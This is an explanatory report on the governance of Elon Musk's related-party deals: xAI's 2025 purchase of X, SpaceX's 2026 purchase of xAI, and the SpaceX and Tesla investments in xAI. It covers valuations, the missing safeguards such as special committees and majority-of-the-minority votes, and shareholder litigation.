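# Musk on Both Sides: The Governance of the SpaceX, xAI and X Mergers

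## Musk's companies and the problem of one controller on both sides of a deal

On 2 February 2026 the rocket and satellite company SpaceX bought xAI, an artificial intelligence developer less than three years old, with its own shares. Elon Musk was chief executive of both companies and held a majority of the votes in each. Less than a year earlier, xAI had bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, also with its own shares, and Musk held a majority of the votes in X too. The two mergers put rockets, satellite internet, a chatbot and a social network into one company, which sold shares to the public four months after the second merger. Deals in which one person can decide for both the buyer and the seller are common in business groups around the world, and lawyers and economists have argued about them for decades.

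### The four companies

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002. It launches satellites, cargo and astronauts for governments and private customers, and it runs Starlink, an internet service that uses about 9,600 of the company's own satellites. Starlink brought in $11.4 billion of the merged company's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company files this statement, called an S-1 for short, with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. SpaceX's other owners included employees, Google, and the investment firms DFJ Growth and Valor Equity Partners. Valor's founder sits on SpaceX's board. Shortly before the listing, Musk held 85.1% of the votes, mainly through shares that carry ten votes each, but his share of the company's value was 42%, according to a Fortune (2026) report on a protest letter from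 public pension officials.

xAI, which Musk started in March 2023, makes the Grok chatbot and trains it in large data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. This is expensive. SpaceX's AI business, which consists of xAI and X, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) drew an unflattering contrast with SpaceX, pointing to xAI's debts, its well-funded rivals and the fact that much of its revenue came from Musk's other businesses. BlackRock, Fidelity and Sequoia were among the investors who backed it, and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, joined them just before SpaceX bought it. Musk had the majority of the votes. The company became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence that October, but most documents about the mergers use the old name.

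Musk bought the social network Twitter in 2022, for $44 billion according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell, Gibson Dunn Guide Musk's SpaceX, xAI Merger*. He took it off the stock market and renamed it X. Investors who helped fund the purchase kept stakes in it, and Musk again held the majority of the votes.

Tesla makes electric cars and large batteries, and was the only one of the four companies with publicly traded shares when the mergers took place. Musk runs it but owns a minority of its shares. Morningstar's *What happens if Tesla and SpaceX merge* gives his holding as 13%, or up to 20% if he uses his options to buy more. Tesla's other shareholders could, in principle, outvote him.

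### From the Twitter purchase to the listing

SpaceX's S-1 gives the dates of the two mergers. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) gives the dates of the investments in xAI, compiled from press reports and Nevada company records. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gives the date of the first filing for the listing.

- **October 2022:** Musk buys Twitter.
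- **March 2023:** xAI begins operations.
- **14 February 2024:** SpaceX moves its legal home from Delaware to Texas.
- **28 March 2025:** xAI buys X with xAI shares, at a value of $33 billion (the X merger).
- **July 2025:** SpaceX commits $2 billion to xAI.
- **January 2026:** Tesla discloses a $2 billion investment in xAI.
- **2 February 2026:** SpaceX buys xAI, and X with it, at a value of $250 billion (the xAI merger).
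- **1 April 2026:** SpaceX files confidentially for a stock-market listing.
- **20 May 2026:** SpaceX makes the S-1 public.
- **11 June 2026:** SpaceX sets the price of its shares at $135.
- **12 June 2026:** SpaceX shares begin trading on Nasdaq.

### Why a shared controller is a problem

People who manage a company handle other people's money, so the law gives them a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders, and not to use their position to enrich themselves at the owners' expense. Directors and executives owe this duty everywhere in the United States. A controlling shareholder, or controller, has enough votes to decide who sits on the board and what passes a shareholder vote. The controller may also owe a version of the duty, but how strict it is depends on the state. All the other owners are called minority shareholders, even if together they own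 more than half the shares. At SpaceX, they owned 58% of the company by Fortune's figure.

A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and someone with power over it, or another company which that person controls or has a stake in. Musk's companies make many such deals. SpaceX discloses that xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025. *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that $430 million of Tesla's sales to xAI that year were Megapacks, large batteries that Tesla also sells to other customers. Purchases like these are fairly easy to check, because an outsider can compare the price with what unrelated buyers pay. There is no such comparison for a merger with a private, loss-making AI company, whose value depends on guesses about the future. Bargaining between buyer and seller normally keeps those guesses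 in check, but the two sides don't have to bargain when one person controls both.

A controller on both sides of a deal can make the buyer overpay. Suppose the controller owns 40% of the buyer and 80% of the seller. The seller is worth $100 million, but the controller has the buyer pay $150 million in cash. The extra $50 million passes from the buyer's owners to the seller's owners, in proportion to their stakes.

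| | As owner of the buyer | As owner of the seller | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller (40% and 80%) | −$20 million | +$40 million | +$20 million |
| Buyer's other owners (60%) | −$30 million | – | −$30 million |
| Seller's other owners (20%) | – | +$10 million | +$10 million |

The overpayment creates no value, so the buyer's other owners pay for both the controller's $20 million gain (the overpayment times the gap between the two stakes) and the windfall to the seller's other owners. If the controller held the larger stake in the buyer, the controller would be tempted to set the price too low instead. The problem remains when the buyer pays in shares, because it then overpays by issuing too many new ones, which leaves its existing owners with too small a stake in the merged company.

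Before the xAI merger, when SpaceX was reportedly considering xAI, Tesla or both as targets, Electrek, a news site that covers Tesla, argued that Musk would be negotiating against himself, with a much larger personal stake in the private companies than in Tesla. This concern is strongest for a deal that involves Tesla. For a deal between SpaceX and xAI, it depends on the price and on how much his stakes in the two companies differed.

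There is evidence that this temptation affects real deals. *Tunneling or Value Added* (Bae, Kang and Kim, 2002) examined acquisitions by members of South Korea's chaebols, the family-controlled groups that dominate the country's economy. When a chaebol company made an acquisition, its share price fell on average, so its minority shareholders lost money. The controlling shareholder gained on average, because the acquisition raised the value of other companies in the group. Economists use the term "tunnelling" for a controller's transfer of value out of one company for their own benefit. Musk's group resembles a chaebol in that one person controls many companies, holds very different stakes in them, and keeps many of them private. But these results are averages from a country where minority shareholders had weak protection, and some individual deals may have been good for everyone. The results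 are a reason to check such a deal closely, but probably not much more.

### The case for such deals

Speed is the most obvious advantage. A sale between strangers can take many months and can collapse at any point. Robert Little, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn who helped lead SpaceX's legal team on the xAI merger, said in an article published by the firm (Gibson Dunn, 2026) that both companies "move very quickly, including in how they approach transactions". He added that the lawyers had to "tackle related party transaction issues", but did not explain how they did so. A common controller also knows both businesses from the inside, and so has less reason than an ordinary buyer to worry that the seller is hiding something and to offer less because of it.

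Some projects may also need both companies. Musk's stated reason for the xAI merger was to put AI data centres into orbit. SpaceX would launch them, Starlink would connect them to the ground and xAI would use them. SpaceX expects to launch the first of these satellites as early as 2028. Gerut described the idea as unproven and largely theoretical. A long-term contract between two separate companies could presumably achieve part of the same result, but companies with different owners would have to renegotiate it each time the plan changed, which is a serious drawback in a field that changes this fast.

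The controller may also have no motive to cheat. If he owned 60% of each company in the invented case, the $50 million overpayment would cost him $30 million as an owner of the buyer and bring him $30 million as an owner of the seller. He would break even whatever the price. This argument could apply to Musk, since TaxProf Blog cites reports that he owned more than half of both SpaceX and xAI.

It is more limited than it first seems. The buyer's other owners still lose $20 million in this version and the seller's other owners still gain it, unless the same people hold the same proportions of each company. A controller who is indifferent to the price has no reason to distort it or to make sure it is right. He may also care about things besides the price, such as rescuing a struggling company because he founded it or promised investors that it would succeed. The important question for the buyer's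 other owners is then whether to buy at all.

A conflict of interest does not prove that anyone lost money. When Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar-panel company that Musk chaired, shareholders sued. After years of litigation, the Delaware courts criticised how Tesla had handled the conflict but found the price fair, as JD Supra recounts.

### The usual safeguards

Lawyers have developed procedures to try to restore the bargaining that is lost when one person controls both companies. The D&O Diary, a blog on the legal liability of directors and officers, cites the financial columnist Matt Levine on what would normally happen if two of Musk's companies merged while publicly traded. The companies would use a committee of independent directors, outside advisers, fairness opinions, a shareholder vote and thorough disclosure, and even then "someone would probably own the shares, dislike the merger,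 and sue".

A special committee is a group of directors, independent of the controller, who negotiate the deal on behalf of the company and can refuse it. If the controller can go around the committee, its members are only giving advice. Independence is hard to establish, because a director with no formal tie to the controller may still be an old friend, or may have made a fortune by investing in his companies. The D&O Diary notes that courts and investors increasingly look at such ties, and at whether the directors could in practice say no. Musk's companies sometimes use special committees. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'* that Tesla and SpaceX each formed one in October 2026 to consider a merger with the other.

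A majority-of-the-minority vote counts only the shareholders who are independent of the controller. In the invented case, the controller holds 40% of the buyer. If each share has one vote and everybody votes, he can win an ordinary ballot with the support of about one in six of the other shares. Under a majority-of-the-minority rule, he needs more than half of them. A controller with 85% of the votes cannot lose an ordinary ballot, so the rule makes an even bigger difference. The rule is weaker if some of the "independent" shareholders also own part of the seller, because they may be happy for the buyer to overpay. It can also let a fairly small group of holders block a good deal in the hope of better terms.

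A fairness opinion is a letter in which a financial adviser, usually an investment bank, says it considers the price fair to one side. The bank has to value the company to write the letter, so at least someone other than the controller has estimated what the company is worth. On its own, a fairness opinion is probably the weakest of the four safeguards, because the company chooses and pays the bank, "fair" usually covers a wide range of prices, and the bank does not assess whether the company should do the deal at all. According to TaxProf Blog, the parties to the xAI merger arrived at their valuations without an opinion from an investment bank.

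Full disclosure means telling shareholders about the controller's interests on each side, how the parties reached the price, and what the directors considered and rejected. The other three safeguards depend partly on disclosure. Shareholders cannot vote sensibly on a deal they do not understand, and they can hardly sue over a bad process they never learn about.

None of these steps is compulsory for every American company. In Delaware, boards use them largely because, under a 2025 change to the state's corporate law, a conflicted deal that follows the prescribed steps can escape the courts' strictest review. Shareholders then cannot win damages over the conflict, according to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials. South Korea relies more on mandatory rules. According to the OECD, a company in a large group there must put any sizeable deal with an affiliate or the controlling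 shareholder to its board for a resolution.

Both of Musk's mergers were between private companies, which are under less pressure to use the safeguards. The D&O Diary points out that Musk could set the relative values of SpaceX and xAI, close the deal and tell the investors afterwards, and that this may have postponed scrutiny until the listing instead of avoiding it. A minority shareholder who learns the terms only after the closing can no longer vote or bargain, and can only sue, stay in or sell, which is difficult when the shares have no public market.

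## xAI's purchase of X in March 2025

Musk announced xAI's merger with X in a post on X on 28 March 2025, the day it took effect. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). Outsiders had little other information because, as Ortutay pointed out in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion* (2025), private companies don't have to publish their finances. Many of the terms became public only fourteen months later, in SpaceX's S-1.

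### How the shares changed hands

A new parent company, X.AI Holdings, took over both the existing xAI and X as subsidiaries, so "xAI bought X" is a slight simplification. TaxProf Blog had inferred this structure from Nevada company records before the S-1 confirmed it. The owners of both companies swapped their shares for shares in the new parent. According to SpaceX, they received 2.776 new shares for each X share and one for each xAI share.

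X still owed its debt after the deal, and its lenders had first claim on its assets. The $45 billion was therefore Musk's value for the whole business, including the lenders' part, and the $33 billion was what he thought belonged to the shareholders. Only the $33 billion counted in the swap. It may be slightly high, since X owed about $12.6 billion at the end of 2024, although Musk could have rounded the number or subtracted some of X's cash from the debt.

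The most detailed outside analysis is *All in the Family*, by Jeff Davis of Mercer Capital, a valuation firm. Davis (2025) calculated that X's owners would get 29% of the new parent and xAI's owners 71% if the swap followed the values Musk gave the two companies. The exchange ratio alone can't confirm this, because the split also depends on how many shares each company had.

X already owned part of xAI. Musk had said in November 2023 that X's investors would own 25% of xAI, according to Outlook Business' *Musk’s xAI Buys X at $33 Billion Valuation*. X got the stake in return for access to its data, and Davis estimates that later share sales by xAI diluted it to around 12%. At Musk's price for xAI, that stake was worth $9.6 billion. So nearly a third of what xAI paid for X was for xAI's own shares, and the remaining $23.4 billion was for the social network itself.

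If the $80 billion covered all of xAI's shares, including those held by X, then adding X's $33 billion valuation counts X's $9.6 billion stake in xAI twice. The merged company would have been worth about $103 billion rather than $113 billion, and X's owners would have held closer to 32% of it.

### Testing the price of X

Musk paid $44 billion for the company in 2022. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought it no coincidence that the 2025 figure of $45 billion was $1 billion higher, Bensinger reported in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*. But many comparisons of X's value confuse the value of the whole company, including debt, with the value of the shareholders' stake. Banks lent $13 billion of the $44 billion, so the shareholders' part was only about $31 billion, which should be compared with the $33 billion in the 2025 deal. On that basis,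 X's backers had roughly got their money back by March 2025, at least on paper.

A few months before xAI bought X, Fidelity estimated that X had lost about 70% of its value, according to AGBI's *Gulf investors rewarded as Musk's xAI absorbs X* (2025). Fidelity had helped fund Musk's purchase of Twitter and regularly published estimates of its stake's value. TechSpot reported that Fidelity valued X at $12 billion in late 2024. That figure seems to apply the 70% fall to the full $44 billion purchase price, which included debt, but a fund values only its shares. A 70% fall in the value of the shareholders' part leaves about $9 billion, or $22 billion with the debt included.

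| | Shareholders' part | With debt |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: Musk's purchase | about $31 billion | $44 billion |
| Late 2024: after a 70% fall | about $9 billion | about $22 billion |
| February 2025: sale of new X shares | $33 billion | $45 billion |
| March 2025: X merger | $33 billion | $45 billion |

The value of shareholders' equity in X more than tripled in a few months. Some of the increase came from xAI, in which X held a stake. In October 2024 Fidelity raised its valuations of both companies, increasing xAI's by around 70%. Fortune (2024) cited a report that the two increases were probably connected through X's stake. Advertisers also began to return to X after Donald Trump won the presidential election and gave Musk a role in government.

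The price seems to come from February 2025, when X sold about $1 billion of new shares at a valuation of $33 billion. That sale would be good evidence of X's market value if the buyers had been independent of Musk, but he was reportedly one of them. Davis puts the sale in a "gray zone" between a market price and one set by insiders. Sherwood News' *Elon Musk's xAI just bought X, formerly Twitter* noted that Bloomberg and the Financial Times had reported values of $32 billion and $44 billion for X that March. Both were probably describing the same share sale, with X's debt excluded from the lower figure and included in the higher one.

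The market for X's loans is better evidence of the company's value, because the buyers had no obvious reason to favor Musk. The banks had been stuck with the loans for two years and sold them at modest discounts in early 2025. Because lenders get paid before shareholders, this suggests that X was worth at least about as much as it owed, but it doesn't show that the shares were worth another $33 billion.

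X's results make that harder to believe. Twitter had revenue of $5.1 billion in 2021. Bloomberg reported that X had $2.9 billion in 2024, based on figures its lenders showed to potential buyers of the loans. SpaceX reports only $2.6 billion for X and xAI combined that year, perhaps because its accounts leave out any payments between the two. Advertising revenue fell from $2.3 billion in 2023 to $1.7 billion in 2024, then rose to $1.8 billion in 2025.

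X's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were $1.2 billion in 2024, a figure Davis calls heavily adjusted. Interest probably consumed all of that, because SpaceX, xAI and X had a combined interest bill of $1.6 billion that year and X owed nearly all of their debt at year-end.

Davis also compares the price with X's results for the last quarter of 2024, multiplied by four. He gets 20 times earnings and 11.4 times revenue, but he appears to have used $32 billion, X's value without its debt and before the February share sale. The full $45 billion gives 28 times earnings and 16 times revenue. In 2022 Musk paid a little over 8 times revenue and about 30 times earnings, which Davis considers too high. Even without the xAI stake, the 2025 price is almost 13 times revenue. X's deep cost cuts explain part of the increase. The rest must be a bet on what X could become inside an AI company.

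SpaceX's accounts also contain an impairment of $3,775 million for 2023, which is a write-down of an asset worth less than its recorded value. It appears under the AI business, but it belongs to X. When Musk dropped the Twitter name, the company had to revalue the brand, which it did by estimating the royalties a brand's owner saves by not having to license one. The write-down left the brand valued at roughly $700 million, but it is little evidence of the price of the whole company two years later. The same accounts show no write-down in 2023, 2024 or 2025 of goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of identifiable assets.

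### The price of xAI

X's owners were paid in xAI shares, so xAI's $80 billion valuation mattered as much as X's $33 billion valuation. Investors had valued xAI at $50 billion in late 2024. By February 2025 it was reportedly raising another $10 billion at a $75 billion valuation. Davis, assuming that this share sale went through, treats it as one of the two bases for the merger price.

xAI cannot have completed a $10 billion share sale before the merger, because SpaceX's accounts, which combine all three companies, show no new preferred stock in the first quarter of 2025 and only $931 million of new common stock. Investors may well have been willing to pay the price Musk named, but they had not yet done so when he named it. In June 2025, xAI arranged for employees to sell $300 million of shares at a price that implied a value of $113 billion for the merged company, which gives Musk's price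 some support.

### One bank and one law firm

Morgan Stanley was financial adviser to both xAI and X. Sullivan & Cromwell acted for both companies and for Musk, and its *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025) lists all three as clients of a single team. Each side would normally have its own advisers to argue over the exchange ratio, but Davis remarks that Morgan Stanley "did not negotiate with itself".

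The bank had also been the lead lender for the Twitter purchase. Bensinger's source said the banks had sold all their X loans by the time of the merger. But X didn't repay the last $1.2 billion of the buyout's original short-term bridge loans until April 2025, so some of the first lenders may still have had money at stake.

There is no public evidence that anyone independent of Musk negotiated for either company. Davis could not find out whether either board had set up a special committee. He thinks Morgan Stanley probably gave no fairness opinion, and that its compliance staff would have objected to giving one to both boards. He also presumes neither board looked at an alternative deal. Musk had a majority of the votes in both companies, so he hardly needed other investors' approval. An xAI investor told Bensinger that Musk informed investors about the merger but did not ask them to approve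 it.

The process fell well short of the usual safeguards, so it gives no reason to trust the price, though the price may still have been right.

### Who had a reason to object

Several large investors owned shares in both companies. Davis names Fidelity, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Vy Capital. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal of Saudi Arabia said that his companies were the second-largest investors in both, that he had asked for the merger himself, and that he expected his holdings to be worth $4 billion to $5 billion after it.

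The exchange ratio does not matter to an investor who owns the same percentage of each company. Suppose Musk's valuations set the split at 71% to 29%, but one was wrong. The table shows what an investor with a 5% stake would have gained or lost if X was really worth $20 billion, or if xAI was really worth $50 billion, its valuation in its last completed share sale. The figures exclude X's stake in xAI.

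| Owner of 5% of | If X was worth $20 billion | If xAI was worth $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| X only | about +$460 million | about −$440 million |
| xAI only | about −$460 million | about +$440 million |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Most criticism of the deal assumes the middle column, in which xAI's investors overpaid for a damaged social network. The right-hand column deserves more attention. X's investors gave up a business with revenue and a famous product for shares in a two-year-old company, at a price 60% above the last one anyone had paid.

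Few real investors held the same percentage of both companies. Davis cites a database that lists 57 shareholders for xAI and only four for X, and although such lists are incomplete, many of xAI's backers probably owned no X shares. They had the best reason to complain, but Davis knew of no lawsuit by the summer of 2025. He suggests that shareholders may have signed agreements that ruled one out. They may also have been content because xAI's value was rising fast, or reluctant to sue Musk because it could hurt their chances of joining his next share sale.

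### The case for the merger, and the rescue

Musk wrote that the companies would "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent". xAI trains Grok on posts from X, and X offers Grok to its users, who number more than 600 million by the companies' count. Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, told AGBI that the deal could make Grok's training more efficient.

xAI had most of this already, however. The two companies had worked closely together since 2023, including on data, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Deal Offers an Unexpected Win for X Investors* (2025) noted, and X had received its stake in xAI precisely for sharing its data. What the merger added was ownership. xAI no longer depended on a contract with a company that owed $12.6 billion and might one day have had to answer to its lenders. Staff and computers could move between the two without anyone having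 to work out who owed what to whom. These are real advantages, but probably not ones that anybody could price at $33 billion.

Critics say the merger was Musk's way of looking after the people who had backed him in 2022. The timing fits, since X's investors had had large losses for two years and the merger gave them a share in the part of Musk's business that investors most wanted. It also helped the new owners of X's loans, because X now had a richer parent company. But X's investors already owned a stake in xAI through X, its advertisers were coming back, and some of the people who supposedly paid for the rescue were also among those rescued. Davis doubts that either group of shareholders minded.

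Bloomberg's *Twitter Backers’ Patience Repaid With $100 Billion SpaceX Stake* (2026) reported in May that the investors who had funded the Twitter purchase stood to make a return of nearly 200%. At the merger price they had little more than broken even, so if the merger was a rescue, most of the benefit came later. Almost all of their profit came from the later rise in the value of their new shares, first in xAI and then in SpaceX. By the time SpaceX made its offer in February 2026, their return hardly depended on X's advertising business. It depended on what SpaceX would pay for xAI, and Musk was on both sides of that deal as well.

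## The $2 billion investments in xAI by SpaceX and by Tesla

Between the two mergers, SpaceX and then Tesla each put $2 billion into xAI, buying new shares alongside other investors. These sums were small compared with the $250 billion SpaceX later paid for the whole company. They still matter because the price of a funding round is usually the best evidence of what a private company is worth, and Musk ran xAI as well as two of the buyers.

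### SpaceX's investment, July 2025

At the end of June 2025, Morgan Stanley announced that xAI was raising $5 billion in equity and $5 billion in debt. Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that $2 billion of the equity would come from SpaceX. Çıtak (2025), in *SpaceX drops $2B into Musk’s xAI*, described this as SpaceX's first investment in xAI and one of its largest in any outside company. The $2 billion was 40% of the equity and 20% of the full $10 billion. The Journal's description of it as "nearly half" of the equity, reproduced in Geek News Central's *SpaceX To Invest $2 Billion Into Elon Musk’s xAI* (2025), slightly overstates the share.

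According to DealStreetAsia's *SpaceX to invest $2b in Musk's xAI startup*, the deal valued xAI at $113 billion. Musk had given it the same valuation in March. SpaceX got a little under 2% of the company.

Reporting at the time did not establish what kind of shares SpaceX bought or who approved the purchase. Even after the xAI merger, TaxProf Blog could not tell which of xAI's companies had issued the shares, and assumed it was the parent. The issuer matters because a stake in the parent included X and its debts, while a stake in the AI subsidiary alone would not have.

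A purchase of this size would normally go to the board, and Musk was not the only SpaceX director with an interest in xAI. Storyboard18's *Tesla to invest $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that Valor Equity Partners is an xAI investor, and Valor's founder sits on SpaceX's board.

As a private company, SpaceX had no duty to announce the investment, and shareholders in American companies don't ordinarily vote on whether their company buys a small stake in another one. They have some rights to information, but none that guarantees a warning before a deal. Federal rules require private companies that pay their staff in large amounts of stock to give those staff financial statements, Texas lets some shareholders inspect the books for a proper purpose, and big investors usually negotiate for regular reports. The Journal got the story from investors close to the companies, and an employee with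 a few SpaceX shares may well have learnt of the investment from the news.

SpaceX and xAI had some business connection, since Grok already handled customer support for Starlink. That is a good reason for SpaceX to be xAI's customer, but a weaker reason for it to own a stake in the company.

### The Tesla shareholder vote, November 2025

The news about SpaceX led someone on X to complain that Tesla's small shareholders deserved the same chance. Musk replied that it was not up to him and that, if it were, "Tesla would have invested in xAI long ago" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Says Tesla Shareholders Will Vote on xAI Investment*, 2025). He said shareholders would vote on it.

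They did so at Tesla's annual meeting on 6 November, on a proposal from a shareholder, not the board. It asked the board to authorise an investment in xAI "in an amount and form deemed appropriate by the Board", according to *Board Authorization of an Investment in xAI at Tesla Motors*, a page from PRI, a network of responsible investors. The proposal set no price or limit, and the result would not bind the board.

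The board made no recommendation because of Musk's conflict of interest. Its chair, Robyn Denholm, told the Wall Street Journal that the directors had not looked into xAI's finances or done the checks they would need before investing (Sherwood News, *Tesla shareholders support Musk much more than Musk's xAI*). Glass Lewis (2025), a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended voting against the proposal, arguing that shareholders should not decide such a matter. It had a point, since shareholders were voting on an investment in a company whose accounts they could not see and their own directors had not studied.

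| | Votes | Share including abstentions | Share excluding abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 1.06 billion | 43% | 54% |
| Against | 916 million | 37% | 46% |
| Abstained | 473 million | 19% | – |

Tesla's bylaws generally count abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed even though more votes were cast for it than against it. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025) noted that it drew more than twice as many abstentions as any other proposal that year. The board specifically mentioned the abstentions and said it would "examine next steps". Later coverage misreported the result. Briefly's *Tesla announces massive investment into xAI* said shareholders had approved a stake in xAI, while EVMagz (2026) said they had opposed a "larger" investment, though the proposal didn't specify an amount.

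The count also included Musk's votes, so this was not a majority-of-the-minority vote. Musk owned about 13% of Tesla's roughly 3.3 billion shares, or some 430 million. If he voted them all in favour, the other shareholders who voted for or against the investment opposed it by about 916 million votes to 630 million.

### Tesla's investment, January 2026

Ten weeks after the meeting, on 16 January 2026, Tesla agreed to buy about $2 billion of preferred stock in xAI's Series E, a $20 billion funding round that xAI had already announced. Tesla disclosed the agreement to shareholders on 28 January in its fourth-quarter update. Mathews (2026), in *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI*, counted it among several "eye-popping surprises" in that day's results.

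xAI was worth $230 billion after the round, according to Electrek's *SpaceX bails out xAI in mega-deal*. That is about twice the price SpaceX had paid six months earlier, and it gave Tesla roughly 0.9% of the company. Preferred stock usually entitles its holders to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company fails or sells cheaply, so Tesla probably had some protection against a bad outcome.

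Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026) quotes the update as saying that Tesla had invested on "market terms consistent with those previously agreed to by other investors". Tesla said it invested because its products that "bring AI into the physical world", such as cars and robots, complement xAI's digital products. Some analysts liked the investment. In a news report carried by LexisNexis, Andrew Rocco of Zacks Investment Research said that, with Tesla's car business slowing, its investors could now share in the AI boom.

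The financial argument is the better of the two. A stake of less than 1% gives Tesla little influence over xAI and no automatic right to its technology. Tesla had also put Grok in its cars without owning any of xAI. Electrek's *Elon Musk is rumored to be floating merger between Tesla, xAI* (2026) complained that xAI was telling investors it would build AI for Tesla's Optimus robots, so Tesla's shareholders might be paying for technology that another Musk company would own. Whether that happens depends far more on the contracts between the two companies than on Tesla's stake.

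*Tesla’s $2 Billion xAI Bet Comes With A Big Pivot* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that Tesla cited a review consistent with the board's fiduciary duties and its policy on related-party transactions. Nasdaq, where Tesla's shares trade, requires the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review such transactions, so Tesla's shareholders had a protection that SpaceX's lacked. But shareholders can't tell from Tesla's statement which directors examined the deal, what they learnt about xAI or whether they considered refusing. Tesla's amended annual report (Tesla, 2026) names eight directors other than Musk who served in 2025, including his brother Kimbal. If Denholm's account before the November meeting was accurate, the board did all its work on xAI within a few months.

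Seventeen days after Tesla signed, SpaceX bought xAI, and Tesla ended up with SpaceX shares instead.

Musk had a stronger motive to overpay with Tesla's money than with SpaceX's because he owned less of Tesla. Suppose each company had paid $1 billion too much for its xAI shares. Musk would have borne about $130 million of Tesla's loss through his 13% stake, and about $420 million of SpaceX's loss if he owned 42% of it, as Electrek reported in February 2026. xAI's existing owners would have gained nearly the full $1 billion from each overpayment. If Musk owned just over half of xAI, his net gain would have been about $370 million from Tesla's overpayment and only about $80 million from SpaceX's. If he also owned more than half of SpaceX, as some reports said, his net gain from SpaceX's overpayment could have been zero.

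### The circular-funding argument

Critics object to both the conflict of interest and the investments' effect on xAI's valuation. Electrek argued that Tesla's $2 billion was "propping up" the price of xAI just before SpaceX considered buying it.

When a private company sells a small number of new shares in a funding round, people value the whole company by applying the price per share to all its shares. Investors in xAI's Series E paid $20 billion for about 9% of the company. The other $210 billion of its valuation was the same price multiplied by the shares not sold in the round. If money from Musk's companies helps a round reach a high price, he can later cite that price as the market's valuation when xAI sells more shares or when another of his companies buys all of it.

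| Funding round | New equity | Money from a Musk-led company | Share of the round | xAI's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | $5 billion | $2 billion (SpaceX) | 40% | $113 billion |
| Series E, January 2026 | $20 billion | $2 billion (Tesla) | 10% | $230 billion |
| Both | $25 billion | $4 billion | 16% | – |

However, other investors put in the remaining 84% and, at least in the Series E, paid on the same terms. Storyboard18 lists Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority, Nvidia and Cisco among xAI's backers, and none of them had to do Musk a favour. This objection is fairly convincing for the Series E. By Tesla's account, the others had agreed the terms first, and it seems unlikely that the price depended on the last tenth of the money. According to TaxProf Blog, Humain alone invested $3 billion that January, possibly in the same round.

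It is less convincing for the 2025 round. Without SpaceX, xAI would have had to find $2 billion elsewhere or settle for $3 billion. Other investors might have filled the gap at the same price, but if xAI could easily have found them, it had little need for SpaceX's money.

Some of the other investors also had reasons to accept a high price. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, including xAI, so some of its investment could come back as sales. Funds that already held xAI shares could report a gain on them when the new shares sold for more. And if the new shares carry a right to be repaid first, as preferred shares usually do, they are worth more than ordinary shares. In that case, applying their price to every share overstates the company's value.

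A harder problem is that outsiders may have paid xAI's price partly because they expected Musk's other companies to support it. They could reasonably count on SpaceX's cash and on Musk's reluctance to let xAI fail. But SpaceX's minority shareholders would provide that support. If the price included the value of the support, SpaceX was paying xAI's owners for help that SpaceX itself would give. Nobody can measure how much of the $113 billion or the $230 billion came from this expectation. The expectation proved correct within weeks of the Series E, when SpaceX took over the whole company.

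The $230 billion valuation is evidence of xAI's value, and most of the money behind it came from outside Musk's companies. But it is better evidence of what investors would pay for a small stake in xAI with Musk's backing than of what xAI was worth on its own.

### The suit over the founding of xAI

Some Tesla shareholders believe that Tesla should have owned xAI from the start and should never have had to buy into it. Rhode Island's public employees' pension fund sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware on 10 June 2024, and the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two other shareholders followed on 13 June. These are derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to Tesla. The shareholders sued nineteen months before Tesla made its $2 billion investment, although Electrek has described the litigation as a challenge to that investment.

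The Tesla shareholders' main claim about xAI is that Musk took a corporate opportunity. Under Delaware law, a director or executive may not take a business opportunity for himself if the company could afford it, it falls within the company's line of business, the company has an interest or a reasonable expectation in it, and taking it would put him in conflict with his duties. In the leading case, from 1939, the president of Loft, a sweets and soft drinks company, had built up Pepsi-Cola for himself with Loft's money and staff, and the court made him hand over his Pepsi shares to Loft. The Tesla shareholders want a similar remedy, the transfer of Musk's xAI stake to Tesla, according to National Technology News' *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion*.

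They also accuse Musk of hiring Tesla's staff for xAI, diverting microchips from Tesla to X and xAI, and using Tesla's data to develop xAI's products. They say the directors failed to stop him. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024) reported that the Cleveland fund's complaint called it "preposterous" that a chief executive could start a competitor and move talent and resources to it with his board's evident approval.

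Musk and the directors answered that the shareholders had not shown that Tesla had "any legitimate interest" in developing a chatbot. They argued that the other complaints second-guessed routine business decisions from which nobody profited unfairly. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025) reports that they also pointed to Tesla's "astronomical returns" to its stockholders. Those returns are a weak legal defence, because a company can do well and still lose an opportunity that belonged to it.

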